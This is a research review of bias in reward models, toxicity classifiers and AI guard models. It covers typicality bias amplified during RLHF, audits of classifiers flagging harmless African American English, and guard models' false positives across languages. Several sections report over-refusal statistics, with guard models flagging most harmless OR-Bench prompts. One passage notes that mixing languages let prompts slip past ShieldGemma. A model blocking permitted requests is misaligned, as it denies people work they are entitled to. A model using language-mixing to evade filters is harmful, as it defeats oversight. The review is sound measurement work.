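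Here r_true is how good the response really is, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The probability π_ref(y | x) comes from a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not trained on human preferences. If α is positive and two responses are equally good, the one with the higher probability under the base model gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether people had rated the response with the higher average log-probability per token as more helpful. This average is surprise with the sign reversed. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. So with Llama,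 each additional unit of surprise lowered the reward by 0.57.

A response's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its typicality relative to its rival went from one standard deviation below average to one above. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness, and got slightly lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This check is weaker because it does not control for correctness, and better responses may tend to be more probable. In one of the four datasets, GPT-4 made the choices, and AI judges may have a separate bias toward predictable text.

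Even in the main analysis, one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organized, and a base model trained on a lot of competent prose could well give it a higher probability. Part of α would then be a reasonable preference for good writing. A base model's probabilities also may not match what is familiar to the rater. For example, a person who grew up speaking AAE may find a sentence ordinary even though the model gives it a low probability.

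HelpSteer's raters were judging helpfulness, and a rater can score a dull answer above an odd one without thinking the odd one is dangerous. The estimate is evidence that reward models learn from ratings that favour typical text, but it does not show that people who label text for harm have the same bias.

### What the bias does in training

Even a modest bias in the ratings can grow during training. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model, often the model that training started from. If π is the chatbot's distribution over responses, training tries to maximize

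average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities are from the reference model's, and β is the weight of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Zhang and colleagues substitute their formula for the reward. The noise ε(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The typicality term contributes exp((α / β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining the powers of π_ref gives

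π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference model gives the first three times as often as the second. With no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the ratio stays at 3:1. If α and β are both 0.5, γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 3², or 9:1. The less common answer's share of the two falls from 25% to 10%, although nobody judged it worse in substance. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.25 raises γ to 3 and the ratio to 27:1.

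The estimates from HelpSteer must be rescaled before they are used in this formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total log-probability of the response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. Even with β as low as 0.05, γ would be about 1.11, and a ratio of 3:1 would become roughly 3.4:1. The data therefore support the direction of the effect, but not an effect as large as the one in the example.

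Chatbots can narrow their output to a few stock responses, a problem called mode collapse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same flat-tyre joke each time. Typicality bias could contribute, but other researchers have traced mode collapse to the training method itself, which tends to amplify majority preferences, and to the earlier stage in which models imitate example responses.

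### Checking a model against its own labels

Suppose raters label 10% of harmless posts in standard English as toxic, and 25% of equally harmless posts in a dialect they do not know. A classifier that learns their labelling habits perfectly will give the two kinds of post average scores of 0.10 and 0.25. If the developers test it on new posts labelled by the same raters, its average scores will match the rates at which the raters label posts toxic, so it will look accurate and well calibrated for both. If the developers corrected the dialect scores to average 0.10, the same as for standard English, the classifier would do worse on the test.

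If raters consistently prefer typical responses, a reward model that gives those responses higher rewards will predict the raters' choices better than one that doesn't, so higher accuracy on held-out comparisons may partly reflect the bias.

A bias in the labels can therefore be detected only by using another source of judgement, such as raters who know the dialect. Suvarna and colleagues found that existing moderation tools matched group members' ratings on an average of 63.6% of posts. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so a tool that called everything harmless would have scored around 60%. The researchers then trained their own classifier on group members' ratings, and it beat the best existing tool by 5.5%. They also tested it against group members' ratings, so the improvement shows that a model can learn those judgements, but not that group members were right when they disagreed with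 outsiders.

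## Why do toxicity classifiers flag African American English?

African American English (AAE) is the best-known example of a way of writing that harm classifiers penalize. Most English text online is not in AAE, which suggests a novelty effect, but the dialect is common in one of the datasets researchers have used most to train toxicity classifiers. About a fifth of the tweets in that dataset were in AAE, and raters had labelled 98% of those toxic, so a classifier trained on it has processed thousands of AAE tweets but very few labelled harmless. The penalty could come from what the classifier learned about the dialect, from the raters, or from a narrower kind of novelty in which the dialect is common but its harmless uses are rare.

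### The 2019 audits

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of labelled tweets. The Davidson dataset (Davidson and collaborators, 2017) has about 25,000 tweets found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech terms. Raters marked each as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset (Founta and collaborators, 2018) has about 100,000 tweets that raters marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

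Neither dataset records dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it from each tweet's words, using a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, matched to census figures on race. They then trained a small neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets not used in training. The network trained on the Davidson dataset wrongly labeled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive white-aligned tweets. The Founta network wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

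The 46.3% figure is imprecise. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the Davidson dataset the same way and counted only 49 AAE test tweets that raters had not labelled toxic. With so few tweets, the true rate could plausibly be from about 32% to 60%, though even the low end is far above 9%.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the Davidson and Founta datasets. It then ran them on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 17.3% of the AAE group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned group's. The one trained on the Founta dataset labeled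 17.8% of the AAE group's tweets abusive, compared with 8.0% of the white-aligned group's.

These flag rates may include correct flags as well as false positives, because nobody had labelled the tweets for harm. The two groups also used different words. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which Black Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of the AAE group's tweets and 0.15% of the other group's. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that word, the Davidson-dataset classifier was 1.2 times as likely to call the AAE group's tweets offensive as the other group's, down from 2.7 times across all tweets, and slightly less likely to call them hate speech. But among tweets containing "bitch", the Founta-dataset classifier called 7.4% of the AAE group's tweets hate speech and only 2.7% of the other group's, a larger ratio than across all tweets. Single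 words therefore account for much of the gap in some comparisons and none of it in others.

### What raters did when told the dialect

Sap and colleagues also split 334 online workers into three groups to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third also saw the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% among those who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the race. Only information about race made a significant difference to whether workers said a tweet offended them personally.

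The instructions also explained that certain words, such as the suffix "-ass", are usually harmless in AAE. Because this taught raters something about the dialect, the experiment tests the effect of unfamiliarity better than a label alone would. But the explanation also hinted at the answer the researchers expected, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the raters were white.

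Some of the people who labelled these datasets may have known very little about the dialect. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela. Choosing raters for their politics does not solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets, and the classifier trained on it still called AAE tweets sexist about twice as often as the other tweets (2.3% against 1.2%).

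### A common dialect with a toxic label

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, measured how much AAE these datasets contain. They classed a tweet as AAE if the dialect model gave it a probability of at least 60%.

| Dataset | AAE tweets | Share of all tweets | AAE labelled toxic | Standard English labelled toxic |
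|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4,878 | 20% | 98% | 80% |
| Founta | 1,265 | 1.4% | 84% | 26% |

Halevy and colleagues list a total of 22,050 tweets for the Davidson dataset, but that figure adds the toxic and hateful tweets together, which counts the hateful ones twice and leaves out the harmless ones. The share in the table is out of the full 24,783 tweets.

The way researchers collect tweets explains much of this pattern. At most about 3% of tweets are harmful, so a random sample would contain very few harmful ones. As Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) explain in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, dataset builders therefore search for words that are common in abuse, and harmless features that accompany those words become linked to the toxic label. Several of the Hatebase terms are common in AAE, so the search for the Davidson dataset collected a lot of it.

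In the Davidson dataset, the odds that a tweet has a toxic label are 49 to 1 if it is in AAE and 4 to 1 if it is in standard English, so they are about 12 times as high for AAE. In the Founta dataset, they are about 15 times as high. If a classifier applied the Davidson factor of 12, a harmless tweet that would score 0.05 on its other features (odds of 1 to 19) would score 0.39 (odds of 12 to 19) if it were in AAE. A real classifier would probably raise the score by less, because the dialect overlaps with other evidence such as swearing.

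The two datasets also allow a rough test of whether rarity causes the penalty. AAE makes up about 14 times as large a share of the Davidson dataset as of the Founta dataset. If rarity were the cause, the Davidson classifiers should have penalized AAE much less than the Founta classifiers. Yet in both 2019 audits, the gap between the dialects in percentage points was at least as large for the Davidson classifiers. The association is similarly strong in both datasets, which fits the results better than rarity does. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

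The errors also count against reversion to the base rate as an explanation, because reversion should make a classifier miss more toxic AAE tweets. Halevy and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, on four datasets combined. It flagged 30.0% of harmless AAE tweets and 4.6% of harmless standard-English ones, but missed only 0.8% of toxic AAE tweets, compared with 15.6% of toxic standard-English ones. It scored AAE tweets higher whether they were toxic or harmless. The 30.0% figure comes from only a few dozen AAE tweets, and the labels may be biased, but the difference in missed toxic tweets is large.

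Sap and colleagues collected toxicity scores from Perspective API in 2018. In the Davidson and Founta datasets, where researchers had deliberately searched for words associated with abuse, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with its toxicity score at 0.31 and 0.45. In two samples of ordinary tweets, the correlations were only 0.06 and 0.04. Part of the drop may reflect how much AAE each sample contained, but if the classifier were reacting to the dialect itself, the correlations in ordinary tweets should have been higher.

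### When only the harmless uses are rare

About 100 of the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset were labeled harmless, compared with about 4,000 of the other tweets. A classifier trained on this dataset could model the dialect well and still treat a harmless AAE tweet as unusual.

The best evidence for this narrower form of novelty comes from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial services, Perspective API and SiftNinja, on 3,728 short sentences. All four correctly classified 98% to 100% of the sentences with harmless swearing, such as a complaint about forgotten keys. They correctly classified only 18.5% to 39.5% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, which are slurs people use for their own group.

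Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, where harmless swearing is common but slurs used in solidarity are rare. The classifiers had learned that some rude words are often harmless, but had seen too few examples to learn this about others.

The classifiers could hardly distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs from hateful ones. Perspective API flagged about 72% of the reclaimed uses and 66% of the hateful ones, while SiftNinja flagged 81.5% of the reclaimed uses and 50% of the hateful ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets of sentences differed in other ways, but it suggests that the classifiers flagged sentences for containing a slur, regardless of how the speaker used it.

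Classifiers make a similar mistake with words for groups of people. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google found that Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". According to Davidson and colleagues, words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments in its training data. In the HateCheck tests, one BERT classifier correctly classified only 20.6% of neutral statements about groups, such as a remark about living with two immigrants. Perspective API correctly classified 84.1% of these, but only 54.0% of positive statements, such as "I love immigrants".

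These results fit a spurious association and narrow novelty equally well, because a word that is rarely used harmlessly is usually used harmfully relatively often. In principle, though, an association depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, whereas scarcity depends on the number of harmless examples. If a word appears in 900 harmful training texts and 100 harmless ones, multiplying both numbers by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so an association should survive. But the classifier would then have 1,000 harmless examples from which to learn when the word is harmless, so any error caused by scarcity should shrink.

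### What later classifiers do

The 2019 audits used small networks and word-counting models, which are now outdated. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective API and two versions of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, including Detoxify Unbiased, which is meant to reduce bias. The researchers scored tweets, subtitles from YouTube film reviews and interview transcripts, and counted the expressions in each sentence that appear in an AAE dictionary.

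They then used regression to separate the effect of AAE expressions from the effects of swearing, grammar and other features of the text. For tweets, the coefficient for AAE expressions was 0.22 with Perspective API and 0.18 with Detoxify, while the coefficients for swearing were 0.86 and 0.95. With Detoxify Unbiased, AAE expressions had no significant effect on the scores for tweets, but they did for the reviews and interviews. Most of the grammatical features had no significant effect. Removing sentences with swear words made no significant difference to the overall results, so swearing strongly affects the scores but does not explain the whole penalty.

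This study has no labels for harm, so some of the higher scores could be correct. Its dictionary also may not pick out AAE very well. White speakers from Ohio used about 480 of the dictionary's expressions per interview, and Black speakers in the other set of interviews used about 434. So the regression may partly measure a penalty on informal English in general.

Resende and colleagues also compared "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you". This matched pair comes closer to testing novelty, because the AAE version contains no slur or swear word.

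| Classifier | Standard spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Detoxify | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 0.02 | 0.53 |

This may not be purely a novelty effect, because "fuhgit" also looks like a disguised swear word, and people do disguise swear words to get past filters. A single example is also weak evidence, especially with a classifier as erratic as Detoxify, which gave "You're white" a toxicity score of 0.88.

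Odd spelling does not generally raise toxicity scores. Röttger and colleagues tested hateful sentences with spaces between the letters of a word or digits in place of letters. Perspective API caught 98.6% of plainly worded statements of hatred, but only 74.0% of hateful sentences with added spaces and 68.2% of those with digits. Both BERT classifiers dropped from around 90% to below 50%. SiftNinja did not follow this pattern, but it caught less than a quarter of the hate in any of these groups. If the classifiers treated odd spelling itself as a sign of danger, it should have helped them catch these sentences. Higher scores for harmless respellings and lower scores for hateful ones would together look like compression of scores toward the middle, but so far the evidence for the higher scores is mostly a few examples.

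More recent evidence about AAE in particular is limited. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a penalty in reward models, not in harm classifiers. Sabadin and colleagues (2026) still rely on the 2019 audits for the size of the penalty in harm classifiers. They also argue that a shortage of data cannot be the whole problem, because AAE is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data.

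### What happens when researchers change the training

Attempts to remove the penalty are also tests of its cause. Xia and colleagues tried to make a classifier ignore dialect. One part of their network, the encoder, turned a tweet into a vector, a second part used the vector to predict toxicity, and a third, the adversary, tried to guess from the same vector whether the tweet was in AAE. They trained the encoder and the toxicity predictor to minimize

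α × L(toxicity prediction, label) + (1 − α) × L(adversary's guess, 0.5)

Here L is the loss and α, set to 0.05, balances the two goals. The second term is smallest when the adversary does no better than chance, so training pushes the encoder to discard information about dialect. This method gives the classifier no new examples of AAE, so if it reduces false positives, the classifier must have been using the dialect, or something close to it, as evidence of harm.

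On the Founta dataset, adversarial training cut the share of African American English (AAE) tweets wrongly called abusive from 20.9% to 17.7% and lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point. On the Davidson dataset, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but Xia and colleagues suspect that this test is unrepresentative because the dataset has few harmless AAE tweets. The method also removed only some of the information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most 10 points, and trying to remove more made the classifier much worse at detecting hate speech.

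Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, changed the data instead. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the Founta dataset without the spam, and it wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. They then trained versions of it on only a third of the tweets, chosen in different ways. Keeping the tweets that were hardest for the model to learn cut the rate to 13.7%, whereas keeping the easiest raised it to 19.5%. The link between dialect and the toxic label was stronger in the easy tweets than in the hard ones.

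Their most revealing result about novelty comes from a run they included only as a baseline, in which they trained the classifier on a random third of the tweets. The false positive rate was 16.7%, almost exactly what it had been with all of them. The training data had about two thirds fewer AAE tweets, and two thirds fewer harmless ones, but the ratio of toxic to harmless was about the same. False positives should have increased if the cause was a scarcity of AAE in the training data, and stayed the same if the classifier had learned to associate AAE with toxicity. However, removing two thirds of the tweets may not be enough to reveal an effect of scarcity, and RoBERTa had already learned from a large body of general text.

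Zhou and colleagues got the largest reduction by changing the labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels (12%). (They counted more tweets as AAE than Halevy and colleagues did because they assigned each tweet to its most probable dialect.) After training on the new labels, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, a quarter fewer than before. The training texts were the same, so greater familiarity with the dialect cannot explain the improvement.

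The new labels corrected for more than dialect, though, because GPT-3 often removed swearing as well, turning "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you". The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. On a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their race, training on the new labels also narrowed the gap in flag rates between Black and white authors, from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Training on the hardest tweets left the gap almost unchanged at 5.3.

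Halevy and colleagues came closest to making a classifier more familiar with AAE. They further trained BERT on unlabelled tweets by African American authors, then trained it to classify toxicity using only the AAE tweets in the labelled data. When a general classifier flagged a tweet that appeared to be in AAE, they used the specialised model's classification instead. The false-positive rate for AAE fell from 30.8% to 26.2% on the Davidson dataset and from 22.9% to 18.3% on the Founta dataset.

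This design was almost certain to reduce false positives, because the specialist could overturn a flag but never add one. The Davidson test set also contained only about 13 harmless AAE tweets, so the average improvement was less than one tweet. Halevy and colleagues judged that the original raters had mislabelled six of the 17 AAE tweets that the combined system got wrong in one of its runs. One of the six, which they had labelled toxic, was about living in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day.

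| Change | Dataset | AAE false-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the dialect | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Hide the dialect | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Keep a random third | Founta | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| Keep the hardest third | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Change 954 labels | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Add an AAE specialist | Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Add an AAE specialist | Davidson | 30.8% | 26.2% |

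The starting rates differ because the researchers used different classifiers and different rules for deciding which tweets were in AAE.

### How much each explanation can carry

Spurious association is probably the most important cause. It explains why the scores of harmful and harmless tweets both shift upward, and why the penalty was no smaller in the dataset with far more AAE. Hiding the dialect removed about 15% of the false positives on the Founta dataset. Association probably accounts for more than that, because the adversary could still often detect the dialect afterwards.

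Rater error can account for at least part of the penalty. Changing 12% of the toxic labels on AAE tweets removed a quarter of the false positives, and telling raters a tweet's dialect made them about a fifth less likely to say it could offend someone. These shares cannot be added to the share attributed to the dialect's association with the toxic label, because mislabelled tweets are one source of that association.

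Real differences in harm could explain some of the gap in raw flag rates, and Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Such differences explain much less of the gap in false-positive rates, which compares only tweets that raters judged harmless. Real harm could produce that gap only if raters missed more of it in AAE than in other tweets, but the experiment with dialect labels suggests that they tend to overestimate harm in AAE.

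Unfamiliarity with the dialect as a whole can explain little of the penalty in these datasets. Even if all of the AAE specialist's benefit came from familiarity, it would account for only about 15% to 20% of the false positives, and the design inflates that estimate. Unfamiliarity with reclaimed slurs and unusual spellings remains a plausible cause, but no study here tested it by varying the number of harmless examples while keeping the ratio of harmless to toxic examples fixed.

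## Do guard models flag harmless text more often when it is unfamiliar?

Guard models cover many more languages than the toxicity classifiers trained on American tweets, so researchers can compare a model's errors in languages it handles well and languages it handles badly. In the results so far, guard models do not flag harmless text most often in the languages they handle worst. In a comparison across eleven languages, all three guard models flagged harmless text least often in romanised Hindi, where they were also worst at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. If they treated unfamiliar text as dangerous, they should have flagged harmless text most often there.

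### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on HateCheck and on Multilingual HateCheck, a similar test set that native speakers wrote or checked in ten other languages. For each language, they used roughly 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. Some mention a minority group, some quote hateful remarks to condemn them, and others contain friendly swearing. They also used about 140 sentences of implicit hate per language, which attack a group without slurs, swearing or open insults.

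The simplest of the five systems is a keyword lexicon, which flags any text containing a word from a list of offensive terms. Another is a toxicity classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. The other three are guard models: two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion).

All three authors have a commercial interest in the paper's argument. Gabriel Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Nicola Harding co-founded the company and Sarah Kingston advises it. They argue that moderation should judge a message by what it does instead of by its vocabulary, and Tuteliq works on systems of that kind. They disclosed this interest, tested none of the company's products, and released their code and the systems' outputs for every sentence.

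They also used the guard models outside their intended task. Developers built these models to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hateful posts, so their high false-positive rates here are a poor guide to their rates in ordinary use. Comparing the same model across languages is more informative, though the sentences are not translations of one another, so some languages may have harder ones.

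### Fewer false alarms in romanised Hindi

Multilingual HateCheck writes Hindi in the Latin alphabet, as many people do online. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 22.7% of the harmless sentences in romanised Hindi, compared with 40–50% in each of the other ten languages. But it also missed 72.1% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, compared with 15.0% in English, so its lower false-positive rate doesn't mean it works better for Hindi speakers.

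The table shows how often each guard model flagged harmless and hateful sentences in three of the languages. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Guard model | Language | Harmless flagged | Hateful flagged | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | English | 41.3% | 85.0% | 0.73 |
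| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Arabic | 43.4% | 50.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Romanised Hindi | 22.7% | 27.9% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | English | 26.2% | 91.4% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Arabic | 28.7% | 36.6% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Romanised Hindi | 19.9% | 22.9% | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard | Arabic | 69.0% | 84.1% | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard | Romanised Hindi | 56.7% | 60.0% | 0.54 |

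In romanised Hindi, each guard model flagged hateful sentences only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The sentences were clear enough, since individual native speakers scored 0.92 on a comparable measure.

A system can therefore have a low false-positive rate because it cannot process the language. The keyword lexicon is the extreme case. It flagged no sentences, harmless or hateful, in Hindi written in Latin letters, because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script. In Arabic, where it matched few words, it flagged 4.3% of the harmless sentences and missed all the implicit hate. In English, where its coverage was best, it flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences.

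The choice of harmless sentences strengthens this effect, because all of them resemble hate in some way. A guard model that flags a sentence quoting and condemning a hateful remark has usually detected the remark but missed the condemnation. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of such sentences. A model that is weaker in a language detects fewer alarming phrases, so its false positives can fall even if unfamiliarity by itself raises scores. These tests could therefore hide a novelty effect that would appear with ordinary text, such as a recipe in romanised Hindi.

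The low rate in Hindi doesn't depend on the threshold. When Sabadin and colleagues also counted the label "controversial" as a flag, the smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 78–85% of harmless sentences in the other ten languages and 68% in Hindi.

A larger model didn't solve the problem either. The average ranking score across the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi rose from 0.65 for the smaller Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. The score barely changed in Arabic and Hindi, and the larger model missed more implicit hate in both.

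These results partly resemble compression, because the flag rates for harmless and hateful sentences move closer together in the languages the models handle worst. The rates meet at around 20–28% for the two Qwen3Guard models in Hindi and at nearly 60% for PolyGuard. But the scores evidently still varied a good deal, for reasons that had little to do with harm. If they had converged on a single value, almost every sentence would have fallen on the same side of the threshold.

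### Arabic and the case for a penalty

PolyGuard's results in Arabic fit the idea that guard models flag unfamiliar text as risky. It flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language. It also missed 15.9% of the implicit hate in Arabic, but no more than 5.7% in any other language except Hindi.

But this is weak evidence for a novelty effect. PolyGuard's false-positive rates ranged only from 57% to 69%, no more than Sabadin and colleagues would expect by chance. Arabic was also one of the seventeen languages in PolyGuard's training data, so the poor results do not show that Arabic was unfamiliar. PolyGuard was even worse at ranking sentences in romanised Hindi than in Arabic, yet it flagged the fewest harmless sentences in romanised Hindi.

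A guard model could also give text in a particular language higher risk scores because of a spurious association. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard model, warns that this can happen when training data use translation as a way to disguise harmful prompts. If most of the Swahili prompts in a dataset are translated attacks, a model can learn to treat Swahili itself as a sign of danger. To prevent this, HaloGuard's training data include both harmful and harmless prompts in all 46 of its languages. The argument for this precaution is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much the precaution helped.

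Chatbots offer a related clue because they also have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations. Of these, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 from the Grok family, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect more unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Grok's rate of unsafe answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

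The researchers checked whether Grok gave safe answers because it had failed to understand the prompt, and found signs of this in only 2.2% of cases. Grok may refuse more readily in less familiar languages, which would be a novelty effect. Testing this would require harmless prompts in Bengali as well, since this test contained only harmful ones.

Mixing languages can also make a guard model less likely to flag a prompt. In *Going PLACES* (2026), which used prompts people had written to test image generators for harm, Google's guard model ShieldGemma passed 2.1% of prompts when they mixed languages but flagged them when they were translated into English.

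### Three languages missing from the training data

The toxicity classifier can serve as a rough natural experiment because its developers trained it on labelled text in eight of the eleven languages, but not in Dutch, Polish or Portuguese. If unfamiliar languages raised its scores, it should have flagged more harmless text in those three.

| Language | Harmless flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
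| Dutch | 39% | 37% |
| Polish | 41% | 46% |
| Portuguese | 58% | 25% |
| Average of these three | 46% | 36% |
| Average of the eight training languages | 51% | 37% |

On average, the classifier flagged a slightly smaller share of harmless text in the languages missing from its training data than in the languages it was trained on, and it missed about the same share of implicit hate in both. Its average ranking score was also slightly higher in the missing languages, at 0.61 compared with 0.57.

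Three languages are too few to show much, however. Dutch and Polish had the lowest false-positive rates of all eleven languages, while Portuguese had the second highest. Of the 165 possible sets of three languages, 28 have an average at least as low as this one, so a random choice would produce such a result about one time in six. A very large increase in false positives for new languages would probably have been visible, but the rates vary so much between languages that a modest effect in either direction could easily be missed.

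The three languages were also missing only from the labelled data. XLM-RoBERTa had already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text in all of them before the developers turned it into a toxicity classifier. The labelled data included German, which is close to Dutch, and Spanish, which is close to Portuguese. A language missing from both stages of training would be a much harder test.

### English prompts from another dataset

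Text can be unfamiliar without being in another language. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three versions of the same guard model, each on a different dataset, and tested each version on all three datasets. Each table cell gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
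|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 13.5% / 14.0% | 12.3% / 15.5% | 3.0% / 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 38.5% / 7.8% | 6.2% / 13.7% | 5.2% / 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | 12.6% / 26.1% | 6.7% / 36.3% | 2.3% / 9.7% |

Within each column, the test prompts stay the same and only the training data change. The versions trained on other data had a higher false-positive rate than the version trained on matching data in five of six cases, and a higher miss rate in five of six. The average false-positive rate was 7% with matching training data and 13% with other data, and the average miss rate was 12% and 20%. Most of the increase in false positives came from testing the WildGuardMix version on Aegis 2.0, where it flagged 38.5% of the harmless prompts.

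This is better evidence that guard models flag harmless text more often when it is unfamiliar, but the datasets also differ in what they label harmful. If WildGuardMix's labels are stricter than Aegis 2.0's, a model that learned them perfectly would flag many prompts that Aegis 2.0 labels harmless. It would also miss few of the harmful ones, and that version did have the lowest miss rate on Aegis 2.0 (7.8%).

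The proportion of harmful prompts in each dataset may also matter. Judging by the published error rates, about half of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are harmful, but only about 7% of those in ToxicChat are. When the versions trained on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix were tested on a different dataset, they always flagged more harmless prompts than the version trained on that dataset. The version trained on ToxicChat had nearly the same false-positive rates on the other two datasets as the versions trained on them, but much higher miss rates. Models would produce this pattern if they fell back on the base rate of harm in their training data when prompts were unfamiliar, provided the training sets have proportions of harm similar to the test sets. A narrower definition of harm in ToxicChat would also produce it.

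### Alarming words are not unfamiliar words

Developers often measure false positives with over-refusal tests, which contain harmless requests that look harmful. The best-known one, XSTest, includes harmless questions with words such as "kill". Some guard models now do well on it. One that Islam and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts and caught 97% of the harmful ones.

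Guard models do much worse on harder tests. *Exstill* (2026), which reports on an AI chip and its developer's own guard models, compares guards on about a thousand of the hardest harmless prompts from a test called OR-Bench. Qwen3Guard models flagged 73–82% of them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. The developer's two models flagged 7% and 15%.

These scores don't show whether guard models rate unfamiliar text as riskier. A programmer's question about killing a process is in ordinary English, and similar questions are common on the web. If a guard model flags it, the likely cause is a spurious association between "kill" and violence. A model could pass or fail every such test whether or not it flags harmless Middle English poems.

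Some multilingual tests have the same limitation. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from local regulations, covering 13 language settings. They made its harmless queries by reversing the intent of harmful ones while keeping the harmful concept. This is a good way to check whether a guard model relies too heavily on alarming words, but a false positive in Turkish could come from the alarming concept, the language, or both.

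*SelfGuard* (2026) made a small comparison of alarming wording and unusual input, using a detector of attacks on AI systems that accept both images and text. The researchers took 218 harmless pairs of images and prompts and made one version with alarming wording, one in which the text had little to do with the image, and one that asked the AI to play a role. Alarming wording caused the most false alarms, at 18%. This fits the view that familiar warning signs matter more than oddness, though the result concerns a single detector, and loosely matched images and text are only mildly strange.

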